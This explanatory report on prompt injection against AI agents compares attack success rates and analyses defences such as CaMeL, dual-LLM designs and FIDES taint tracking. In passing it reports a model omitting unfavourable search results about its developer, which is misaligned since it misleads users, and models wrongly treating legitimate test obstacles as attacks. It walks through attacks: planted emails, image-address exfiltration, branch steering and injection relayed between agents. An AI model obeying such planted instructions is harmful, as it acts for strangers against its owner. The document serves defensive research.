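Developers now publish much lower figures. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* covers the system card Anthropic published for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. No attack on the model succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On a newer Gray Swan benchmark for indirect injection, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time, compared with 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8, 2.6 per cent for Mythos 5 and 2.8 per cent for Fable 5.

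The marketing firm Digital Applied (2026), citing Fable 5's system card, reports that adaptive attacks in coding tests succeeded 0.41 per cent of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09 per cent against Opus 4.8. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario, but the firm's summary doesn't make clear whether the rate is a share of attempts or of scenarios. The two can differ widely. For Opus 4.5 with thinking, the coding result was 0.3 per cent of attempts but 10 per cent of scenarios.

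OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13 per cent and GPT-6 Luna 95.80 per cent for resistance to indirect injection, according to Bao (鲍), *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report on the October 2026 system card. OpenAI had strengthened the models by training them on successful attacks from GPT-Red, an automated attacker. On a separate test of whether the models put higher-ranking instructions first, Sol scored 99.99 per cent and Luna 99.79 per cent.

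| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 15 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 15 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, 129 browser scenarios | Not stated | 0% |
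| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI, indirect injection | Not stated | 2.9%, if the score is the share of attacks resisted |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI, indirect injection | Not stated | 4.2%, on the same assumption |

Only the first four rows can be compared with one another, because those models faced the same benchmark with the same number of attempts. Even among those rows, small gaps mean little, such as Opus 5's 0.6-point lead over Mythos 5. The 0.2-point gap between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 is probably noise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, explains that Anthropic's Fable and Mythos releases share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards, mainly for biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic treats Mythos 5's results as applying to Fable 5 "by extension".

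Each developer chose the attacks and scenarios for the tests it ran itself, so GPT-6 Sol's 2.9 per cent and Opus 5's 2.0 per cent don't show that the two companies are nearly equal. The drop from Opus 4.5's 33.6 per cent after ten attempts to Opus 5's 2.0 per cent after 15 doesn't measure progress either, since Gray Swan's attacks and scoring changed in between. The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is better evidence of progress, because both models faced the same test.

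These figures are also slightly out of date. In November 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5.2, and OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for models including GPT-6.2 Astra.

An outside company, PromptArmor, has tested Google's Gemini 4 with its *FrontierBreach* benchmark, which gives models long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. The attacks are modelled on ones PromptArmor has found in real products. The company says this is the only known benchmark with a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has an interest in showing that models are vulnerable, and one success is little evidence of how often attacks work. But if the claim is right, Gemini 4 Carbon would have had a perfect score on the older benchmarks even though an attacker could still fool it.

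Similarly, Opus 5 resisted every attack in the 129 browser scenarios, but the attack on Rehberger's web page still worked against it in Claude Code. Even if the scenarios had been a random sample of real attacks, no successes in 129 would still be consistent with a true success rate of about 2.3 per cent (three divided by 129).

### The case for using them anyway

A defence that fails against a determined expert can still prevent most of the harm if most attackers are neither determined nor expert. The injections Google found on the open web were mostly crude, and the invoice emails of October 2026 contained instructions that some models recognised and reported. If the number of attempts stays the same and they remain like these, halving their average success rate halves the number of incidents.

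Safeguards around a model can greatly reduce the success rate of attacks. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's published figures, reports that browser attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 80.41 per cent of the time without safeguards and 7.43 per cent with them. For Sonnet 4.6, the rate fell from 55.41 to 4.05 per cent. Anthropic's browser safeguards for the previous version, Opus 4.5, included a detector and an improved system prompt, two of the methods that Nasr and colleagues had broken. Nasr and colleagues consider detectors limited but still useful, because they are easy to add and block unsophisticated attacks.

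Safeguards help less when an attacker keeps trying. In the computer-use test, they only reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts from 78.6 to 57.1 per cent. Choosing a more resistant model can help more than adding a filter to a weak one. With the models' thinking turned off, a single attempt succeeded 0.71 per cent of the time against Opus 4.5 without safeguards, and 18.9 per cent of the time against Sonnet 4.5 with them.

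The failure rates of a model and a detector can be multiplied together only if the two fail independently. If a model obeys 5 per cent of injections and a detector misses 10 per cent, independent failures would let through 0.5 per cent. But a message that reads like ordinary business may fool both for the same reason, as the EchoLeak email fooled Microsoft's classifier before it reached Copilot. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked against several detectors combined. The multiplied figure is therefore a best case, and a company that uses it to justify giving an agent more power could end up less safe than before.

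Teaching a model to distrust what it reads can also make it a worse assistant. Anthropic found two cases in which early versions of Opus 4.5 left out something relevant during simulated tasks. In one, the model misreported unfavourable search results about Anthropic's safety work. Anthropic thinks the best explanation is a side effect of its measures against prompt injection. OpenAI noticed a related problem in GPT-6, according to Bao. The models sometimes wrongly treated obstacles that were part of a test as injection attacks. A personal agent that made the same mistake might dismiss a bank's real fraud warning because it arrived by email and told the reader to act.

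## What is gained by separating the model that reads from the model that acts?

Some developers accept that a model may obey a stranger's instructions, so they design the agent to limit the harm. They split the work between two models. One plans the task and calls tools but never reads a stranger's text, and the other reads that text but has no tools. A hostile email then can't add a tool call to the plan, however persuasive it is. It can still put false information into the calls already planned. An agent built this way also can't do some of the things people ask of a personal assistant.

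### One principle and six patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, state the principle behind these designs: once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. The agent's output must not cause harm later either, for example through a link that carries private data. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so each of their six patterns gives up some tasks in return for security.

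Willison (2025) argues that a designer should assume anyone who gets text into a model's context controls everything the model outputs next, including its tool calls. Taking away the model's tools therefore limits what the attacker gains.

The action-selector pattern is the strictest of the six. The model translates the owner's request into one of a fixed list of actions and never receives the action's output, so no stranger's text reaches it. Such an agent can open a settings page, but it can't read an email and act on the contents.

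In the plan-then-execute pattern, the agent writes its list of tool calls before it reads anything. If the owner asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe, it commits to reading the calendar and then emailing John. A stranger's invitation could change what the email says, but not who receives it. But the agent also can't change its plan when it finds something unexpected.

The map-reduce pattern gives each document to a separate copy of the model, which may return only a restricted answer, such as whether the document is an invoice. Code or another model then processes the answers. A malicious document can cause the model to wrongly label it an invoice, but it can't affect how the agent treats the other documents. The pattern only works for tasks that can be divided into small questions about one document at a time.

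The dual-LLM pattern splits an agent into a planner with tools and a quarantined model without them. The planner can pass along the quarantined model's results but can't read them, so it can't adapt to what they contain.

Code-then-execute extends this by having the planner write the whole task as a program, including its calls to the quarantined model. A program can contain loops and conditions, and other software can check each step as it runs. But the planner must foresee every step and write correct code without seeing the data.

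Context minimisation removes text that the model no longer needs. A shop's chatbot might turn a customer's request into a database query, then delete the request before it writes the answer. This prevents the request's wording from influencing the answer, but the answer also misses anything the query left out. For a personal agent, this pattern matters mainly when the owner pastes in text that a stranger wrote.

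Several of these patterns stop a stranger from triggering an action but not from influencing one. For example, an agent that commits in advance to finding and moving files could still be tricked into moving sensitive ones to a public network drive. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore recommend combining patterns.

### Two models and a controller

The dual-LLM design dates from April 2023, when Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed it as a way to build at least part of a safe assistant. It has a third component, the controller, which is ordinary software. The controller runs the tools, stores the results under names such as $VAR1 and carries them between the models. If the owner asks for a summary of their latest email, the steps are:

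1. The controller gives the owner's request to the planner.
2. The planner asks the controller to fetch the latest email and call it $VAR1.
3. The controller fetches the email and stores it. The planner sees only the name.
4. The planner asks for the quarantined model to summarise $VAR1.
5. The controller puts the email's text into that request, runs the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2. It tells the planner only that the summary is ready.
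6. The planner asks the controller to display $VAR2, and the controller shows the owner the summary.

If the email contains an instruction to delete the owner's mail, it may influence the quarantined model, but that model can only produce text. The planner, which can delete mail, never receives the instruction. This protection doesn't depend on detecting the attack.

The protection fails if the quarantined model's text reaches the planner, because an injection can make the quarantined model write a second injection for the planner. Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories and the controller can check that its answer is one of them before passing it on. He worried that developers adding features later would let other text through by mistake, and he called his own solution "pretty bad" because of its complexity and its effect on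 the user's experience.

This design would have blocked the harmful actions in three published attacks. When Miggo's researchers asked Gemini about the user's schedule, a planner would have needed only to read the calendar and display an answer, so the planted text could not have created a new event. Comet's agent could not have opened local files while accepting a meeting. The invoice emails of October 2026 could not have made an assistant forward them when asked for a summary.

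In EchoLeak, Copilot leaked the data through its answer, without making a tool call. A quarantined model that reads a hostile email alongside private documents could still write those documents into an image address, and the controller would display the image. Willison's rules therefore also forbid outbound links and images wherever untrusted text and private data mix. Another remedy is to summarise each email separately, as in map-reduce. Superhuman's assistant could then have leaked only the attacker's own message through its summary. Neither measure prevents a hostile email from putting false information in the summary the owner reads.

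### Sending Bob the document he asked for

A wrong value can do as much damage as an extra tool call. For example, a user may ask an agent to send Bob the document he asked for, when the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the document's name. A dual-LLM planner can write all the steps without reading the notes, but a wrong address or document name in them could still send the document to the wrong person or send Bob the wrong document.

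| Step | Source of the information | What text planted in the notes could change |
|---|---|---|
| Open the notes | The owner's request | Nothing |
| Find the document's name | The quarantined model, from the notes | The name |
| Find Bob's address | The quarantined model, from the notes | The address |
| Fetch the document | The name found earlier | Which document the agent fetches |
| Send it | The document and address found earlier | Who receives which document |

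If someone else can edit the notes, they can add text that makes the quarantined model return their own address instead of Bob's. The agent then performs the planned steps in order but sends the document to the attacker. Bob himself could plant the name of a different document and receive something the owner never meant to share. The planner can't detect either attack, because it receives only the names of the variables.

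Researchers at Google DeepMind described this weakness in 2025 and proposed a system to address it, CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"). Willison, who had not known about the flaw in his design, called CaMeL the first credible defence he had seen that didn't rely on adding more AI. The planner turns the owner's request into a program in a restricted version of Python. A custom interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time and records where each value came from and who may read it. It treats anything derived from an untrusted value as untrusted too.

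Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, describes the policy as a small function that receives the requested call, its arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call. In Willison's example, the policy always allows the agent to read the latest email, but allows it to send one only if the recipient is trusted. Bob's address came from the notes, so it's untrusted. If the owner's policy lists it as a known address, the agent sends the message. Otherwise, the agent can ask the owner to approve the message.

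CaMeL can't tell which address is Bob's. If he has a new address that appears only in the notes, the interpreter treats it as it would an attacker's address. CaMeL asks the owner before sending the document, whereas an ordinary agent might send it without asking. This protects an owner who knows Bob's address or checks it, but does little for one who approves everything.

The protection also depends on what the policy checks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of these designs, includes an example in which CaMeL extracts a recipient's address from an email. The policy in the example requires the subject and body to be trusted, but not the address. A theorem in the paper guarantees that untrusted text can't change any value that tests as trusted, so an injection can't alter the subject or body. The guarantee doesn't cover the address, which remains marked as untrusted,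 so an injection could change it and this policy would still let the message go to the wrong person. Somebody has to write and maintain a suitable policy for every tool, and Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, doubts that ordinary users can.

The split also benefits privacy. Reading an email is easier than planning a task, so a small quarantined model could run on the owner's computer while a larger planner runs on a company's servers, and the company would see the request but not the email.

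### What CaMeL costs

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks under attack with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84 per cent for the undefended agent. None of the kinds of injection CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens, which nearly tripled the cost of running the models.

Newer measurements show a loss much larger than seven percentage points. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL with five other models on 57 AgentDojo tasks in banking, travel and Slack, using the original code and policies. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

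| Model | All tasks, undefended | All tasks, CaMeL | Travel, undefended | Travel, CaMeL | Slack, undefended | Slack, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2 | 52.6 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 95.2 | 42.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2 | 40.4 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 95.2 | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5 | 38.6 | 80.0 | 60.0 | 95.2 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2 | 28.1 | 60.0 | 25.0 | 81.0 | 23.8 |
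| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7 | 26.3 | 65.0 | 10.0 | 76.2 | 28.6 |

CaMeL reduced utility more than any of the nine other defences in the study on four of the five models. Most of these models are small and cheap, and CaMeL needs a planner that can write a correct program without seeing the data, so a stronger planner might lose less utility. But strong performance on the tasks themselves isn't enough to prevent a large loss, as DeepSeek-v4-Flash performed best of the five without a defence and lost the most utility with CaMeL.

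The type of task also seems to matter. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost nothing on travel but more than half their score on Slack. Ma and colleagues classify 13 of the 20 travel tasks, but none of the 21 Slack tasks, as fully specified, meaning the request states the action and all its details. Most Slack tasks require the agent to find something first, such as a new colleague's email address on her website. CaMeL marks such values as untrusted, so some of the failures may be policies blocking legitimate calls that an owner would have approved. Ma and colleagues left out AgentDojo's office tasks, which are the closest to a personal agent's work with mail and calendars.

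In the same study, no more than seven of 389 attacks (1.8 per cent) succeeded against CaMeL with any model. All the successful attacks were in travel tasks. This may be because the agent has to repeat what the quarantined model found in hotel reviews, and it can pass on a false recommendation without making a forbidden tool call.

How much security the separation adds depends on the model. AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded 58.6 per cent of the time against undefended GPT-4o-mini and never against the same model with CaMeL. It succeeded only 0.3 per cent of the time against undefended Claude Haiku 4.5, and CaMeL didn't lower that figure. Someone who added CaMeL to Haiku would lose 30 percentage points of utility in exchange for protection against attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain. That could still be worthwhile for an agent that handles payments, since the model's own resistance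 isn't guaranteed.

### When the steps are in the email

The main objection to all these designs is that some requests can't be planned in advance. If an owner asks a dual-LLM agent to add the action items from Julia's latest email to a to-do list, the planner can specify every step: fetch the email, have the quarantined model extract the items, and add them to the list. But if the owner says "do what Julia's email asks", the planner can't specify what to do after fetching the email, because Julia may want a meeting, a file or a payment, and only the quarantined model is allowed to read her request.

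Ma and colleagues call a request "action-open" when the owner leaves the choice of action to the content. In one AgentDojo task, for example, the agent must do everything on a to-do list published on a web page. Ma and colleagues distinguish such requests from requests to pay the bill in a certain file, where the owner chooses the action but the file supplies the amount and the payee. CaMeL can plan such a payment and apply its policy to the payee.

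Few AgentDojo tasks would expose the problem. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only six, out of 97, that require the agent to plan after reading something. If the undefended agent completed all six and CaMeL completed none, those tasks would account for most of the seven-point difference between the two agents with o3.

Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 60 tasks that require such planning, in shopping, software projects and daily life. Each task also contains a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that tells the buyer to log in first. Undefended agents using GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.5 completed between 52 and 60 per cent of the tasks. With CaMeL, agents using the same models completed none. No attacks succeeded either, but this is weak evidence of security because the agents completed no tasks.

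The zero is probably too pessimistic as a forecast for an ordinary owner, because the researchers chose only the kind of tasks CaMeL handles worst. Ma and colleagues also point out that CaMeL would need extensive new policies for this benchmark, which is why they didn't run it there. But even an owner who spells out everything may run into a page that demands an extra step, since they classify 18 of the 60 tasks as fully specified.

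### How the designs' supporters reply

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that the problem should rarely arise in an email and calendar assistant, because the choice and order of its actions shouldn't depend on untrusted text. A program can handle details the planner doesn't know. If an owner asks the assistant to tell regular collaborators about a holiday, the planner can write a loop that finds them and emails each one, without knowing who they are.

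Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also consider a harder request, to reply to an email with the information its sender wants. The steps are predictable: read the email, work out what the sender is asking for, search recent mail and reply. But the sender still decides what the assistant looks for. The researchers warn that a hidden instruction could make the assistant find extra sensitive information and conceal it in the reply. Fixing the plan in advance doesn't prevent this, because the owner did ask the assistant to reply to the sender. A policy on who may read each piece of information could prevent it, if the owner has one.

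Ma and colleagues take the opposite view, that owners typically leave details or whole actions open. Neither group measured what real owners ask for, so we don't know what a typical owner would lose by using these designs. Logs of ordinary requests, sorted by how much each leaves to outside content, would help answer that question more than another benchmark would.

There is also a case for refusing some of these requests. An owner who tells an agent to do whatever an email says lets the email's author choose the action. AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded against undefended GPT-4o-mini in 87.5 per cent of such action-open cases, compared with 43.3 per cent of fully specified ones. There were only 24 action-open cases, but Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a similar gap. The attack on Claude Desktop also exploited an action-open request. A dual-LLM agent would have prevented that attack because it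 would have had to ask the owner which actions to take.

### Plans with branches

Another reply is to write a plan that covers many possibilities. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, tried this with agents that operate a computer through its screen. These agents normally look at the screen before every click, but a planner kept away from untrusted content can't. Their planner writes a program with conditional branches before the agent starts. At each branching point, a quarantined model describes the screen, a second check compares the description with what the planner predicted, such as a login page, and the program follows the matching branch.

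The average plan had 213 lines of code, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines, five calls and four branches for CaMeL's plans in AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the agents kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. Some smaller open models did up to 19 per cent better with the design than without it, perhaps because the detailed plan helped them.

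Attackers can exploit the branches in a plan. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan already contained a branch for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent followed the plan and clicked the fake one, which led to the attacker's site. They call this "branch steering". A CaMeL policy can check the recipient of an email, but a click at a certain point on the screen has no fixed meaning for a policy to check. Foerster and colleagues also tested other safeguards, such as comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and asking a second model, but found ways around these too.

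A planner could handle Julia's email in the same way, by preparing one branch for scheduling a meeting and another for sending a file. The quarantined model would choose between them, which fits Willison's exception for fixed categories. This would restore some of the lost usefulness, but a hostile email could trigger any action that had its own branch. That risk would be acceptable for filing a message or drafting a reply, but a branch that makes payments would give strangers much of the power the design was supposed to deny them.

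### When one agent gives work to another

CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when several agents work together, even if each uses CaMeL. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a system in which a main agent could call one agent to read a database and another to send messages. They asked it to send Julie a Slack message summarizing some job applicants. Text planted in the database made the system also email the applicants' details to an outsider.

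The first two agents worked as designed and kept the database text away from their planners. But the main agent put the summary into the sentence it sent to the messaging agent, which treated the whole sentence as its user's request. The messaging agent's planner read the planted instruction as trusted text and added an email to its plan.

The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels, one for instructions and one for untrusted values that the receiving planner can't read. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with separate CaMeL agents and never with multi-CaMeL. The difference between the last two is too small to mean much, so the demonstration is stronger evidence that the second channel is needed. The tests included no policies on where data could go, so they measured only whether an attacker could change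 the plan. Multi-CaMeL agents completed fewer tasks than undefended ones, but the gap was modest for the strongest models.

### Partial versions and a commercial product

A planner can also encounter hostile text in the descriptions of its own tools, which it has to read to know what the tools do. An add-on from a stranger could include an instruction in its description. *SPA* (2026), which applies advance planning to agents that keep running across requests, describes an earlier system called ACE that prevents this. ACE's planner works with abstract tools derived from the owner's request alone, such as a generic tool for sending a message. Separate software matches these abstract tools to the installed ones after the plan is complete.

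*PlanGuard* (2026) lets the agent read untrusted text and choose its own actions, but checks those actions against a plan made by a separate planner that is isolated from the text. This takes two additional model calls, one for the planner and one for a verifier that checks the details of the proposed tool call. An attacker might fool the verifier by getting the agent to copy an injection into those details. *PlanGuard* argues that this is difficult, partly because fields such as dates reject unexpected text. The argument is weaker for email, one of the most common tools in a personal agent, because the body of an email accepts any text.

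ConductorOne describes a commercial product based on Willison's idea, in which agents handle requests for access to company systems. Quarantined agents read what people write and turn it into a structured form, and privileged agents, which never receive the original text, can approve or deny access. The company writes that even a fully compromised quarantined agent "has nowhere to go".

That claim depends on what the structured form can contain. If its fields accept only fixed values, such as the name of a system or the length of access, an attacker can make a false request but can't give the privileged agent instructions. But ConductorOne also mentions summaries. If a summary written by a quarantined agent reaches the agent that approves access, it could carry an injection, just as the summary of job applicants carried planted text. Restricting the length of a field doesn't fully solve this.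 Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a 30-character limit on the names of software functions when a coding agent reads strangers' documentation, but Willison suspects a creative attacker could fit something harmful into even that.

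## How does taint tracking keep untrusted text from triggering an action?

With taint tracking, the software around an agent records where each piece of text came from and refuses some tool calls once the agent has read something untrusted. The agent can still read anything, so taint tracking is more flexible than a dual-LLM design, which keeps strangers' text away from the planner even when the owner has asked for nothing risky. Engineers have long used this kind of tracking, known as information-flow control, to keep secrets and hostile input away from sensitive parts of a program. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES.

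### Labels and joins

FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, where untrusted means a stranger could have influenced the data. The confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data. Tools attach both labels when they fetch data, and they can label each field separately, so an email's timestamp can be trusted while its body is untrusted. The owner's request normally counts as trusted and readable by anyone.

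When the agent combines two pieces of data, the software computes the result's label with an operation called a join, written ⊔. For integrity, untrusted wins:

trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

For confidentiality, the reader sets intersect, because a text made from two documents is safe to show only to people who may read both:

{Ana, Bo, Cy} ⊔ {Bo, Cy, Di} = {Bo, Cy}

The join is the least strict label that is at least as strict as both of the originals. Having a join for every pair of labels is part of the definition of a lattice. Because the agent combines labels with joins, the order in which it reads things doesn't affect the final label, and reading more never makes the label less strict.

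Nobody can reliably tell which words in a model's context influenced its output. FIDES therefore assumes they all did and gives each output the join of all the labels in the context.

### The check before each tool call

Before it runs a tool call, FIDES compares the labels with a policy for that tool. The policies use two rules:

- **Trusted action:** the agent may take a consequential action only if the model chose it in a trusted context.
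- **Permitted flow:** the agent may send data only if every recipient is in the data's reader set.

Ordinary code makes this comparison, so an attacker can't change the result with persuasive text. The permitted-flow rule limits who can receive private data when an action runs, but a stranger can still trigger the action. The trusted-action rule lets the agent send data to people outside the data's reader set only when no stranger's text could have prompted the call, so the owner probably intended it.

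In their tests, Costa and colleagues required a trusted context for payments and deletions. Sending an email had to satisfy at least one of the two rules, and adding people to a calendar event had to satisfy both.

### The Project X emails

In one of the researchers' examples, the owner asks the agent to summarise recent emails about Project X and send the summary to the owner's manager. Suppose there are two such emails. One is from Ana, a colleague, to the owner and the manager. The mail software trusts the company's verified addresses. The other email is from an outsider to the owner alone, and it contains an instruction to forward the top email in the mailbox to the outsider's address. The table shows what happens if an ordinary agent reads both emails with the policy checks on.

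| Step | Label of the new item | Context afterwards, or result |
|---|---|---|
| The owner makes the request | Trusted; anyone | Trusted; anyone |
| The agent reads Ana's email | Trusted; Ana, owner, manager | Trusted; Ana, owner, manager |
| The agent reads the outsider's email | Untrusted; outsider, owner | Untrusted; owner |
| The model tries to forward the top email to the outsider | Untrusted; owner | Refused |
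| The model tries to send the summary to the manager | Untrusted; owner | Refused |

The outsider's request fails both rules, because the context is untrusted and the outsider is not in the reader set. It would fail even if the model had treated the instruction as legitimate. Unfortunately, the owner's request fails both rules too. If the outsider had copied in the manager, the final reader set would have been {owner, manager}, and the agent could have sent the summary under the permitted-flow rule.

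### How FIDES lets the summary through

FIDES avoids refusing the owner's request by keeping the outsider's words out of the context. When a tool returns data that would make a trusted context untrusted, the software stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only its name, as in the dual-LLM design. The planner can still read trusted data such as Ana's email. The task then takes four steps:

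1. The planner reads Ana's email and the name of a variable that holds the outsider's.
2. It asks a quarantined model to summarise both. The software stores the summary in another variable, labelled untrusted and readable only by the owner.
3. The planner proposes to send that variable to the manager. It has seen only trusted text, so its decision to make the call is trusted even though the summary is not.
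4. The trusted-action rule allows the call. In the tests, this rule looked only at the decision to make the call and ignored the labels of the contents.

As in other dual-LLM agents, the outsider's instruction can't trigger a tool call, but it could still corrupt the summary, for example by making it empty. A stricter policy would require the contents to be trusted too, but then the agent could never send anyone a summary of outside mail.

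Sometimes the planner needs information from the hidden text before it can continue. If the owner asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar, the planner's next step depends on whether the emails contain one. It can send that question to a quarantined model whose output the software restricts to yes or no. FIDES records the type of each piece of data alongside its labels, so a policy can bar untrusted text but let the planner act on an untrusted yes or no, which is too short to carry an instruction. If the answer is yes, the planner has the quarantined model extract the meeting's details into a variable, then passes the variable to the calendar tool without reading it. The emails' senders still control whether an event appears and what it says.

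The planner can also open a variable and read everything in it, which CaMeL doesn't allow. The context then becomes untrusted. The agent can keep using harmless tools, but it needs the owner's approval to make payments or delete anything.

### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with one of the benchmark's fixed attacks. The table gives the results with GPT-4o. The attack counts leave out cases that the researchers thought AgentDojo had scored incorrectly, and the last column shows the average across the benchmark's four environments.

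| Agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 152 | 84% |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 61% |
| Ordinary agent, policy checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES, policy checks | 0 | 50% |

With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either agent. AgentDojo had counted three successful attacks against FIDES, all in the Slack environment, but the researchers found that the benchmark sometimes counted as successes calls that the policy had blocked, or messages that the policy allowed because they leaked nothing.

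The researchers' choice of labels also helped. They marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so no attack could arrive through a mislabeled field. The zero result shows that the rules work when the labels are right, and a test with fixed attacks could show little more about a system of this kind.

Hiding text produced a gain of about 8 percentage points, the difference between the last two rows. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that handled variables better, the gain was 16 points. When both ran without policy checks, FIDES with o1 did only 6.3 points worse than an ordinary agent. That gap measures the effect of working with variables, not the full effect of the security measures. With GPT-4o, working with variables lowered the score by 23.7 points, and full protection lowered it by 34, from 84 to 50 per cent.

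Many of the failures were intended refusals. In several banking tasks, the agent had to read a file and follow the instructions in it, but it couldn't make a payment after reading the file. In another task, the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions were hidden, but the amounts were trusted and visible. The model picked out a large amount and changed the password without reading any descriptions, which completed the task within the rules.

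### What the guarantee covers

Costa and colleagues proved that their method can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Suppose d₁ and d₂ are two versions of the owner's data that differ only in what is secret, which we can write as d₁ ≈ d₂. Let g be the combined effect of a particular series of tool calls on the data. Explicit secrecy means that

if d₁ ≈ d₂, then g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂)

An observer who sees only public data therefore can't learn the secrets from the effects of those calls. However, the property takes the series of calls as given, and secrets can affect which calls the agent makes. For example, an agent might order groceries every week unless the owner's bank balance is low. The shop could infer something from a missed order, and FIDES would have no tool call to check.

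A stronger property, non-interference, also covers this kind of leak. The researchers rejected it because the agent could use almost no tools with publicly visible effects after reading something secret.

A stranger's text can also influence an action even when none of its words appear in it. Software can track this influence when the plan is a program with visible branches. *SPA* uses a "program-counter label", which gives every step inside a branch the label of the condition that led to it. If a program messages the manager only when an email mentions a delay, the message counts as untrusted even if the owner wrote every word of it. But when a model reads the email and decides whether to send the message, there is no visible branch, so FIDES has to assume that everything in the context influenced each call.

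### Labels that spread too far

Because joins only make labels stricter, an agent that reads one untrusted newsletter in the morning might be unable to pay a bill in the afternoon. Researchers call this label creep. In the extreme case, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls label explosion, every item ends up with every restriction, so the labels no longer distinguish anything.

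Dividing the work among several agents slows the spread of sensitive labels. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of 5 to 20 agents, without using a language model, and counted the tool calls that ran with a sensitive label or introduced one. Labels spread less when agents could communicate directly, because routing a message through an intermediary gave the intermediary the label too. With five agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, sending everything through a central agent raised the share of affected calls by about 5 percentage points over the ideal layout. Assigning the sensitive tools to particular agents also reduced the spread. But labels still spread in the ideal layout, so the researchers concluded that a workable system also needs safe ways to relax them.

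There are two established ways to relax a label. Declassification permits the release of specified secret information, and endorsement lets selected untrusted data count as trusted for a particular purpose. Both require a person or a rule to determine when the exception is safe.

Another approach is to work out which inputs the model used. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this by examining attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier words. A model can attend to a passage without using it, so the researchers trained Sightline on labelled examples to tell the two apart. Set to miss about 1 per cent of real influences, it removed 44 to 66 per cent of the unnecessary taint labels in calls from software it had not seen before. In a test with an agent, it removed about half of them, and no attack got past the integrity policy.

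Sightline gives up certainty for this. The 1 per cent is an average that applies only if new inputs resemble the ones used to set the threshold, and an attacker can write an email that doesn't. The possible benefit also depends on how much the cautious rule overstates the influence of inputs. In the researchers' sample of ordinary programs, only 12 to 14 per cent of inputs had no influence on the output, though the share may be higher in a personal agent's long conversations.

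### Asking the owner fewer questions

When a policy blocks a call, the agent can ask the owner to approve it. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) present Prudentia, a system built on FIDES and meant to reduce the number of these requests. Several of them also worked on FIDES. FIDES doesn't tell its planner what the policies are, so the planner may open a variable it didn't need to read and lose the use of its tools. Prudentia's planner can see the policies and its own current label. Before it opens a variable, it is supposed to explain why it needs to and list the calls it plans to make next.

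Prudentia can also ask the owner to endorse a piece of text instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email lists ten tasks that each require a consequential action, the owner would otherwise have to approve ten calls, but endorsing the email first reduces that to one answer. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes this as separating permission to trust data from approval to perform an action.

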